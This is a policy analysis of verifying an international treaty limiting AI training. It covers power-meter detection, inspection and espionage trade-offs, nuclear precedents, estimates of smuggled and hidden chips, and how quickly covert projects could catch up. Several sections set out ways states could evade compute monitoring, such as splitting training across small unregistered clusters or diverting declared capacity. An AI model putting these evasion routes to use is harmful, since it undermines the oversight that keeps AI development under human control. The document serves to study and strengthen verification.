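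Combining readings does not help when permitted work regularly resembles training. The meter detects a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work, including large batches of inference, can have the same one. A chip's own power controls can also produce a regular signal. Inspectors could keep a list of known harmless signals for each site, but the operator might then try to make training look like one of them.

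Inspectors also need a complete record of normal activity. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the record, the detector was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is obvious, but if training gets into the record, the detector may miss later violations without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore need to guard the recording process and keep testing the detector with known examples.

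Before treating an alarm as a violation, the inspectors could ask for an explanation, repeat the measurement and visit the site. Each step makes it less likely that a false alarm will restart the race, but leaves less time to respond if the violation is real.

### When openness threatens security

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because letting a rival verify compliance, for example through inspections, may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same building and satellites or spies cannot tell from outside which is happening.

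In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. The same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, so an inspector checking for forbidden training could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute and which sites support the armed forces. Even a simple activity log might reveal when a company runs its experiments. A rival could also store the records and learn more from them later with better AI.

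Governments that fear espionage will restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of espionage. Daley thinks better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder in some cases.

Gan's spending limit gives an idea of how much this might matter. With a 12-month window, no affordable amount of monitoring deters cheating if the cost of monitoring rises from 27m to more than 47m. A treaty that looked worthwhile on financial grounds would therefore fail if each government valued the harm from exposing its secrets at about three quarters of the cost of inspections.

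The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the ban they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not from seismology.

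No technical test can settle what counts as adequate verification of an AI treaty. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty in 1988, he told Congress that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." The treaty went ahead because enough people accepted that its inspections were adequate.

Because governments fear exposing their secrets, it is also hard to tell why one refuses to admit inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite research on Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. A government may refuse access to a data centre because it is training a forbidden model there, or because the building holds military secrets.

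The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would expose fewer secrets by releasing only the answer to an agreed question. They also suggest that armed forces could keep some monitored chips in containers at undisclosed locations. Daley proposes that technicians measure how much information each method leaks, and that the inspected country be able to see which records the inspectors keep. But he thinks nobody has shown that such a system could protect secrets from a rival state.

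The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and almost every country has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities. Baker takes this as evidence that sharing the locations of data centres need not be an insurmountable obstacle. Revealing what happens inside them is a larger concession, especially if the leading company's training methods are worth more to a rival than its chips.

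### Doubts about both governments

Much of the American debate is about whether China would cheat, but China would have reasons to doubt the United States as well. The United States probably has more advanced chips, and some of them serve its military and intelligence agencies. Its frontier companies are private, so Washington would be promising to control businesses that stand to gain a lot from stronger models. A new president could abandon the treaty, as one did with the Iran nuclear deal. American officials would worry more about the Chinese state ordering companies to conceal a programme.

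In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that outsiders should not have to take developers' safety records on trust. Cryptography can prove that an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the audits the United States, China and the European Union already conduct depend partly on developers' reports about their own systems, which do not replace outside checks.

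A lower chance of detection may be enough to deter the country that is ahead, but that country may also need more confidence that its rival will comply. Suppose that in Gan's example the United States would have 60% of the control and China 40%, whether under the treaty or in a race. A 17% chance of detection would then deter the United States, while deterring China would take 43%. But if the chance of detection were 60%, the United States would comply only if it were at least 23% confident that China would too, while China would need to be at least 14% confident in the United States. The United States needs more confidence because, as the leader, it has more to lose by waiting while its rival advances.

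Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that doubts about intent, access and verification could undermine even the AI dialogue between the two governments. Those doubts will matter much more for a binding limit on training.

A government can also weaken a treaty without hiding anything. Under Plan A, national regulators would face constant pressure to interpret the rules generously. They might approve a training run slightly above the limit, exempt a military laboratory or accept an audit months late. They could also weaken the limit by leaving it unchanged while algorithms improve.

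Each of these decisions could have an honest explanation, so each is only weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose a government that intended to cheat would be twice as likely to grant an exemption as one that did not. By Bayes' rule, one exemption would raise a rival's suspicion from 30% to 46%, a second to 63% and a third to 77%, if the decisions are independent. Yet the rival may never see a decision serious enough to justify ending the treaty, and may loosen its own rules instead. The two countries could then gradually return to racing without either making a secret advance.

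Nuclear inspectors have also let some problems pass. The IAEA can report a country simply because it cannot verify compliance, but Baker finds that it appears to reserve formal reports for clear evidence of serious violations. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by defining significant breaches in advance and responding to minor ones with small penalties such as extra inspections, as Daley proposes. The two countries would also need a joint procedure for updating the training limit, so that neither could weaken it by delaying updates.

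Inspectors who look only at chips may not notice if regulators tolerate forbidden research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help enforce limits on research, on the assumption that countries won't trust each other to police themselves.

### The record of nuclear inspections

Baker examined the strongest verification system in each of three areas of nuclear arms control: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and banning tests. None of the three systems had a known major failure, and together they detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

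However, there were only a few such attempts. If there had been three, and inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting each one, they would still have caught all three one time in eight. Any violation that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record.

The IAEA's work at declared sites is the closest parallel to inspecting declared data centres. Countries report their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to check those reports. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion, far above the 32% that would deter cheating in Gan's example. It achieves this partly by random sampling. If an operator had tampered with 5% of a large number of containers, inspectors who checked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. The same method could help inspectors confirm that racks of chips match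 their declarations.

The IAEA typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon the material could be made into a weapon. That would be too slow for AI, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, and an operator could start and finish it between visits. Chips also keep no lasting physical trace of a past computation comparable to a missing quantity of plutonium. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring or records that the operator cannot alter.

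Some treaties have worked with few inspections or none. The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviets feared inspectors would spy. Later treaties allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year. A 2002 treaty had no verification rules of its own, and US intelligence agencies said they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an earlier treaty's inspections ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway because it could not easily afford to maintain a larger arsenal. A government can therefore trust a rival that has little to gain by cheating, but a decisive lead in AI could be much more tempting than a few extra missiles.

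Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training need not be harder than successful nuclear inspections. This would include developing secure ways to inspect chips and setting up a limited verification system early that governments could strengthen later. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, but this took decades, and governments may not have that long to develop one for AI.

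The weaker systems failed mainly at sites that countries had not declared. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite these inspections, governments gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate. It still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

Even excellent inspections of declared data centres can give only limited assurance that a country is complying with an AI treaty, because they can miss training on undeclared chips. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that the other side is cheating, split equally between misuse of declared chips and a covert project on undeclared ones. If inspectors would detect 90% of the misuse but none of the covert projects, a year of inspections that find nothing lowers that estimate only to 19%, and nearly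 all of the remaining suspicion concerns undeclared chips.

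## How much computing power could be hidden

Inspectors cannot directly count chips that nobody has declared, but they can work out how many there might be. They start with all the AI chips ever made and subtract the ones they have located and the ones that no longer work:

hidden chips ≤ chips produced − chips located − chips lost.

The number of missing chips gives an upper limit on the computing power of a covert project, because some of those chips will be in warehouses and ordinary offices and unrelated to the project.

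The ceiling is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a small error in either one can change it a lot. Suppose the production figure is 200 million H100e and inspectors have located 198 million, which makes the ceiling 2 million. If the production figure could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the true ceiling could be anywhere from zero to 4 million.

### How inspectors would narrow the gap

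Supply records do most of the work. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN, so its books and its customers' sales records cover most of what inspectors need to count. They cover much less of China's own production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how uncertain an outside count is. It adds up the compute available to Chinese companies from each source:

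| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate calculation based on the compute that Chinese models need also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude. Estimates for Chinese-made chips alone span more than 500,000 H100e, partly because outsiders don't know exactly how powerful some of them are. Treaty auditors inside the factories could make a much better estimate if the factories showed them complete records.

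Sales records also show who bought a chip, but someone else may have it now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, but an inspector relying on import records would have wrongly assumed that Megaspeed still had them.

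Monitoring power use helps to find large sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because satellites and electricity grids reveal them. An H100 needs roughly a kilowatt including cooling, so 500,000 of them would draw about 500 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Chips spread across many sites are harder to detect this way, so power monitoring limits the size of a hidden site more than the total number of hidden chips.

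Inspections work best when other evidence has shortened the list of places to visit. Suppose five of a country's 10,000 large industrial buildings contain hidden chips. A hundred random visits would have a 5% chance of finding at least one. If intelligence had narrowed the list to 200 buildings that still included all five, a hundred random visits would have a 97% chance.

Informants can expose a site that leaves no trace in sales records or electricity data. A covert project needs engineers, electricians, guards and officials, and the more chips it runs, the more people know about it. But inspectors cannot control when someone will come forward, and an informant takes a much greater risk when the government runs the project.

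Chips also wear out. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That is one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about one every six years for each chip. If every failure were permanent and the project had no replacements, it would lose about 16% of its chips a year and have 17% left after a decade. Many faults are repairable, so real losses would be lower, although ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips. A government could also report working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would need to see the remains before subtracting those chips from their estimate.

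Outsiders can trace only a small part of the world's compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public information on more than 500 large systems and estimated that they made up 10–20% of existing capacity. Governments with access to company records would start with far more information, but they would still have to locate a lot of compute before a treaty could take effect.

### Chips already smuggled into China

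American export controls offer some evidence of how well chips can be tracked, though the controls have been lax. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at that time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI discounts these allegations for false or exaggerated claims, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000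 H100e. The published estimate combines the two distributions.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators had correctly identified 300,000 smuggled H100e, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. A single case can also change these estimates substantially. When prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

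Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, by routes that Kondi (2026) mapped in *Covert Compute* using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of such chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 560,000 H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate but much less carefully derived.

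Smuggled chips would not necessarily be hidden from a treaty's inspectors. The smugglers were avoiding American officials, and selling the chips is legal inside China, so many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could declare. A treaty would also give American inspectors much wider access to sites in China than export officials have had. But most known smugglers were businesses trying to make money. A government that wanted a covert project could plan the diversion itself and stop the dealers from talking to journalists.

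### What Plan A's percentages refer to

The discussion of Plan A includes four figures for hidden compute, which measure different things. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could divert without the United States ever getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China began a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. The table converts each figure using the plan's assumption that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

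| Figure | What it measures | H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% traced | All existing chips, leaving 1.5% missing | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 0.1–1.4% | 80% interval for China's diversion | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| 1.5 million | Median for China's diversion | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The 98.5% figure comes from Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 1.5% of the world's compute, or 3 million H100e, is just above the top of the supplement's interval and about twice its median of 1.5 million, so it is a cautious estimate of how much could escape. The median doesn't account for inspectors finding some of the chips after the deal begins. The project in the scenario has a third of the median, which is on the small side of the plan's own estimates of what China could hide.

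Astral Codex Ten also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. That does not follow from tracing 98.5% of the world's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. If that share held in 2029, China would have 25 million H100e. If all 3 million missing H100e belonged to China, inspectors would have traced only 88% of its chips.

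The United States could also hide chips, and it has more of them. If it and its allies held the other seven eighths, hiding 1% of that share would give a covert project 1.75 million H100e, more than the median for China. The supplement's interval covers only Chinese diversion, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the United States.

All the conversions depend on how quickly the world builds chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the stock would have to slightly more than double every year to reach 200 million by early 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published earlier by the same group, projected 100 million by December 2027, which implies a similar pace. If slower growth brought the total to only 100 million, the same percentages would yield half as many hidden chips.

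China may already have received more restricted chips through smuggling than the covert project in the scenario would use. On Epoch AI's central estimate, inspectors would have to account for about a quarter of the smuggled chips to keep the hidden share to 0.25%, even if they traced every other chip in the world. The Plan A team has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

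### What a small share could train

A project with 500,000 H100e would have one four-hundredth of the world's compute in Plan A's 2029. With each chip running at 40% of its peak, as in the earlier estimates of training time, it could carry out

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

in a year. That is about 6,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The project would pass that limit after less than an hour and a half. Rahman quotes an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, which the project could match in about four days.

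| Hidden chips (H100e) | FLOP in a year | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 6,300 |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 19,000 |
| 3 million | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | 38,000 |

Counting chips could not realistically make a 10²⁴ FLOP limit physically impossible to break, because about 80 H100-equivalent chips could reach it within a year. Inspectors would have to trace over 99.999% of today's stock of more than 20 million to rule that out.

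The limit still has some use, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low enough to leave room for some cheating. A violation becomes an existential threat only if the project can reach a dangerous capability before somebody discovers it. How much compute that takes is unknown. One reader of Plan A argued that 1.5 million H100e might already be plenty, because a common rough estimate puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the peak rate of a single H100. On that estimate, the hidden chips could in principle match more than a million brains. But nobody knows how to write software that uses chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, so the comparison shows only that hardware would not be an absolute barrier.

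### Training spread across many sites

A developer normally puts the chips for a large training run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication, so chips in different places can train a single model. The MIRI draft requires registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a developer could split a training run across smaller clusters without registering any of them.

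Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated such training and found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit with clusters too small to register, given up to two years. The cost rises steeply with scale:

| Size of the run | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

The resulting models would also be worse than expected from their total compute. Rahman estimates that a scattered run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one data centre, roughly the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. These results extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than the biggest in the table. The finding that small clusters can break the 10²⁴ limit is much more reliable, since it requires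 only about twice the compute of that published run.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarised the same research a month before the paper came out and proposed that registration also depend on a cluster's memory, so that more small clusters would have to register. This would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman concludes that technical measures alone are insufficient, but that monitoring becomes workable again if a chip registry is combined with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The cost increase comes from the simulation. The rest is a judgement, and the paper and the summary do not confirm each other because they come from the same organisation.

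The judgement is most convincing for large projects. Before the rule change, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a few dozen sites and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP nearly 5,000. If each site had a 0.1% chance per year of being reported, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 3% for the smaller run and 99% for the larger. The 500,000 H100e in Plan A's scenario would occupy more than 31,000 sites if they were split into clusters of 16. A covert project of that size would probably have to choose between a few big sites, which are easier to see from outside, and thousands of small ones, which many more people would know about.

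### A decade or a year

According to Astral Codex Ten, a Chinese project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader found similar dates in the covert-project branch, where the project surpasses top human experts around 2043 and reaches superintelligence around 2044. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence would arrive in 2031 if the countries raced instead. The reader asked why a covert project would take over ten years to do the last year of work, particularly when Plan A makes nearly all research methods public. China would also be unlikely to accept a pause that left its models a year behind American ones, so the project could start close to the frontier.

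One of the plan's authors replied that progress depends heavily on compute and the covert project would have very little. In early 2029, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalent chips would be doing AI research, 200 times the project's 500,000. Progress is fast in the final year of a race because an enormous number of chips are running experiments and AI researchers, and the covert project could run far fewer of both.

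The reply makes sense, but the length of the delay depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project would need 200 years to do the last year of work. If progress rose with the square root of compute, the project would need about 14 years, which happens to match the scenario's date of 2044. If progress rose only with the fourth root, the project would need less than four years. The square root is only an illustration here; the plan used a different model.

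The choice of comparison matters too. The 100 million H100e would belong to many competing companies that duplicate one another's work. If the last year of a race needed only the 20 million H100e of one leading company, a covert project would be much less far behind. On the square-root assumption, one year of work would take this long:

| Hidden chips (H100e) | If the race uses 100 million H100e | If the race uses 20 million H100e |
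|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3 million | 6 years | 3 years |

The claim that a covert project needs more than a decade therefore looks fragile. It holds for the scenario's small project if the whole industry's compute is the right comparison. With the supplement's median of 1.5 million H100e, it fails in both columns. With that median, the estimate would exceed ten years only if progress depends on compute more strongly than a square-root relationship implies.

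The date of the deal could matter just as much, because an early treaty gives inspectors much more time than a late one. Another of the plan's authors wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion, when little work remained. If only three months of full-speed work remained, a project with 500,000 H100e would need three and a half years to finish it on the square-root assumption, instead of 14.

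That time matters because a covert project is more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. The author who answered the objection was very confident that by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors, would let inspectors rule out a covert project. Without that technology, the author was less sure, but still thought inspectors would very probably detect a project of this size. Another participant in the discussion put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project above 70%, in a world so worried about AI that it had dismantled its chip industry. If the chance were 70% over ten years, or about 11% each year, a project that needed 14 years would have a 19% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 49% for one that needed six years and 70% for one that needed three.

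These figures assume that the project keeps the same chips and learns nothing new from outside, but Plan A's open research would let the project do more with those chips.

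## How the limit on secret training rises over time

A secret programme can grow more dangerous while a treaty is in force. Its government might acquire more hidden chips. Researchers elsewhere might publish better algorithms, which would let the same chips train more capable models. And if declared data centres keep growing, a government could eventually get more compute by diverting a small share of their capacity than it could hide elsewhere. A treaty needs a separate remedy for each of these problems, and some remedies for one problem make another worse.

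### A frozen limit and a shrinking window

In Gan's 36-month pause, neither country advances, but both keep installing chips, so compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats, it gains on the leader through its own research and diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, then fades as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap with a leader that has stopped.

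If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. During the pause, G stays the same but a rises. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a doubles every year. For a follower that starts with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, this simple formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI becomes more capable, gives 8.61 and 5.74.

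If the leader can restart immediately, the catch-up time is also its response window. As the window shrinks, deterrence becomes more expensive:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the treaty after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
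| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country in this example, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the burden of any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the treaty's benefits, even though the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

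The date moves a long way when Gan changes the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the treaty can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on diffusion (41% of its initial progress) | 2.5 |
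| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the treaty lasts almost until the end of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

Rivals with closer to equal compute have less time to respond, because a follower with more compute depends less on diffusion and more on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. A treaty between these two rivals could start only if monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

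If the countries are equal in capability too, a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts. No treaty can then hold if a six-month lead is decisive, but if it takes a 12-month lead, a treaty can hold until month 12.4.

Matching safety research makes compliance safer, which gives both countries more reason to comply and to pay for inspections, though it doesn't slow a cheater down. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut lowers the risk under compliance in the example from 10% to 6.8%, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

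The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The risks in the example are also much lower than those in Gan's simulations, where a race carries an 80% risk. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The treaty could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is much more reliable than any of these dates, provided a secret programme can use the growing compute.

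### How much more trust the treaty needs

As the window shrinks, each country also needs to be more confident that the other is complying. Gan does not calculate the required confidence, so the table below illustrates it by combining Gan's payoffs and catch-up times with the confidence formula used earlier. The table assumes both countries pay for the most monitoring they would accept.

| Month | Chance of detecting cheating in time | Confidence each side needs |
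|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 36% |
| 6 | 43% | 47% |
| 12 | 38% | 65% |
| 18 | 33% | 94% |
| 24 | 27% | No level is enough |

By month 24, the chance of detection is below the 32% needed to deter cheating. A government would then gain by cheating even if it were certain that its rival was complying, so more trust would not save the treaty.

These figures assume that both countries' cheating becomes harder to respond to at the same rate. In Gan's main example, only the follower's cheating becomes harder to respond to, while the time available to respond to a secret advance by the leader stays at 12 months. To comply at month 12, the follower then needs to be about 60% confident and the leader about 40%. At month 24, the leader would still comply if it were 44% confident, but the follower would have a reason to cheat however confident it was.

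A clean record raises a government's confidence that the other side is complying, but the confidence it needs rises faster. Suppose the government starts out 50% confident and believes that any cheating would have begun on the first day. After 12 months without detecting cheating, it should be about 66% confident, which is just enough. After 18 months, it should be 73% confident but needs to be 94% confident. To reach 94% by then, it would have had to start at about 85%.

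### Whether cheaters can use the new chips

In Gan's model, a follower that cheats in month 24 benefits from two years' growth in national compute. Plan A is meant to prevent this. According to Astral Codex Ten, auditors in the chip factories would make sure that every new chip went to an inspected data centre. A covert project would then have only the chips its government hid before the deal.

Gan's assumption fits a country that secretly uses declared data centres for forbidden training, or a treaty that registers existing chips but does not cover chip factories. Plan A's assumption fits a covert project under a treaty with audited factories. The difference is large. In the simple formula above, a secret programme whose compute never grows needs 12 months to catch up whenever it starts. If 16% of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, the time needed would rise to about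 13 months by the end of the second year. A covert project with 1% of the follower's compute would need about 28 months, even if it learned from other people's work as easily as the full programme did.

There is good reason to think audits of new chips could work. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought several hundred thousand H100e into China by the end of 2025, but no such audits were in place then. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and factory audits would not undo that.

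However, the audits would have to be extremely good because Plan A involves making so many chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, calculates from the plan's supplement that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Starting from 200 million H100e, the world would add nearly 20 billion. If auditors missed even one part in 13,000 of the new compute, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would double.

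The hidden chips would still be a tiny share of the world's compute. This is reassuring while inspected projects keep advancing, but less so under a freeze, when the absolute number of hidden chips matters more.

Misuse of declared compute is a bigger danger in this world. One per cent of 20 billion H100e is 200 million, as much as Plan A projects for the whole world at the start of 2029. Forethought expects another hundredfold increase by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. One reader objected that extra chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. That is a good reason to doubt the 2040 figure, but even a few weeks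 would leave inspectors very little time.

Compute grows more slowly in the later part of Plan A, when the countries hold the ceiling at expert level for about five years. The supplement's figures for 2034 to 2040 imply that compute doubles every one to three years, compared with every six months in Gan's model. Under the simple formula, the catch-up time would stay above 6.89 months for about four years if compute doubled every 18 months, compared with less than a year and a half at Gan's rate.

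But Plan A also makes the two countries more evenly matched. Its research is public, and Forethought reports that China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% by 2040, while the United States' share would fall from 80% to 35%. If the countries were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, the treaty could hold for about 31 months at the slower rate of growth, according to Gan's formula for equal rivals. On either calculation, monitoring would have to become cheaper or more effective before the five years ended.

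### When the ceiling rises

For several years before that freeze, Plan A's capability ceiling rises, which makes it harder for a secret programme to get ahead. Gan finds that a follower cannot overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main example, the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable. The leader can match that speed by using slightly less than 1% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% in a race.

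The leader can stay ahead and still have too little time to respond. If it gives only that 1% to capability research while the follower races, its lead shrinks to almost nothing. If it gives 5%, the follower never overtakes it, but the catch-up time falls to 4.5 months at one point, below the 6.89 months the treaty needs. A slowly rising ceiling therefore protects better against a small covert project than against a government that can divert a national programme.

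The higher the ceiling, the more a government could gain by stealing a finished model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, guards would search people for drives, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 years at about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. The connection could be faster if the model were much larger, but data centres with millions of customers would still need a way to send out answers without letting the weights out.

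A model that can do AI research by itself would be especially valuable to a thief, because it could look for better algorithms using far fewer chips than it would take to train the model.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree on how to measure this progress. GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times as much compute as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If progress continued at the lower rate, a run of that size could match GPT-5 in a little under four years. At the higher rate, it would take about one year.

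Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly to allow for this. Their draft would also use monitored training runs to track how capable small models are becoming, and would lower the thresholds if necessary. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Lowering a threshold works only while inspectors can still find the chips, so the draft's ban on research also matters.

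Better algorithms could help a covert project more than extra chips would. The table shows roughly how long a covert project would take to do the work that a race would do in its last year. As in the earlier illustration, it assumes that progress rises with the square root of compute and that the race uses 100 million H100e. Each row also assumes that new methods increase what a chip can do by a constant factor every year.

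| Yearly gain from new methods | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 times | 7 years | 5 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 3 years |

Tripling the hidden chips saves a secret project six years if training methods don't improve, but only one year if they improve threefold each year. A treaty that traced nearly every chip but let methods spread freely could therefore lose most of the time it had gained.

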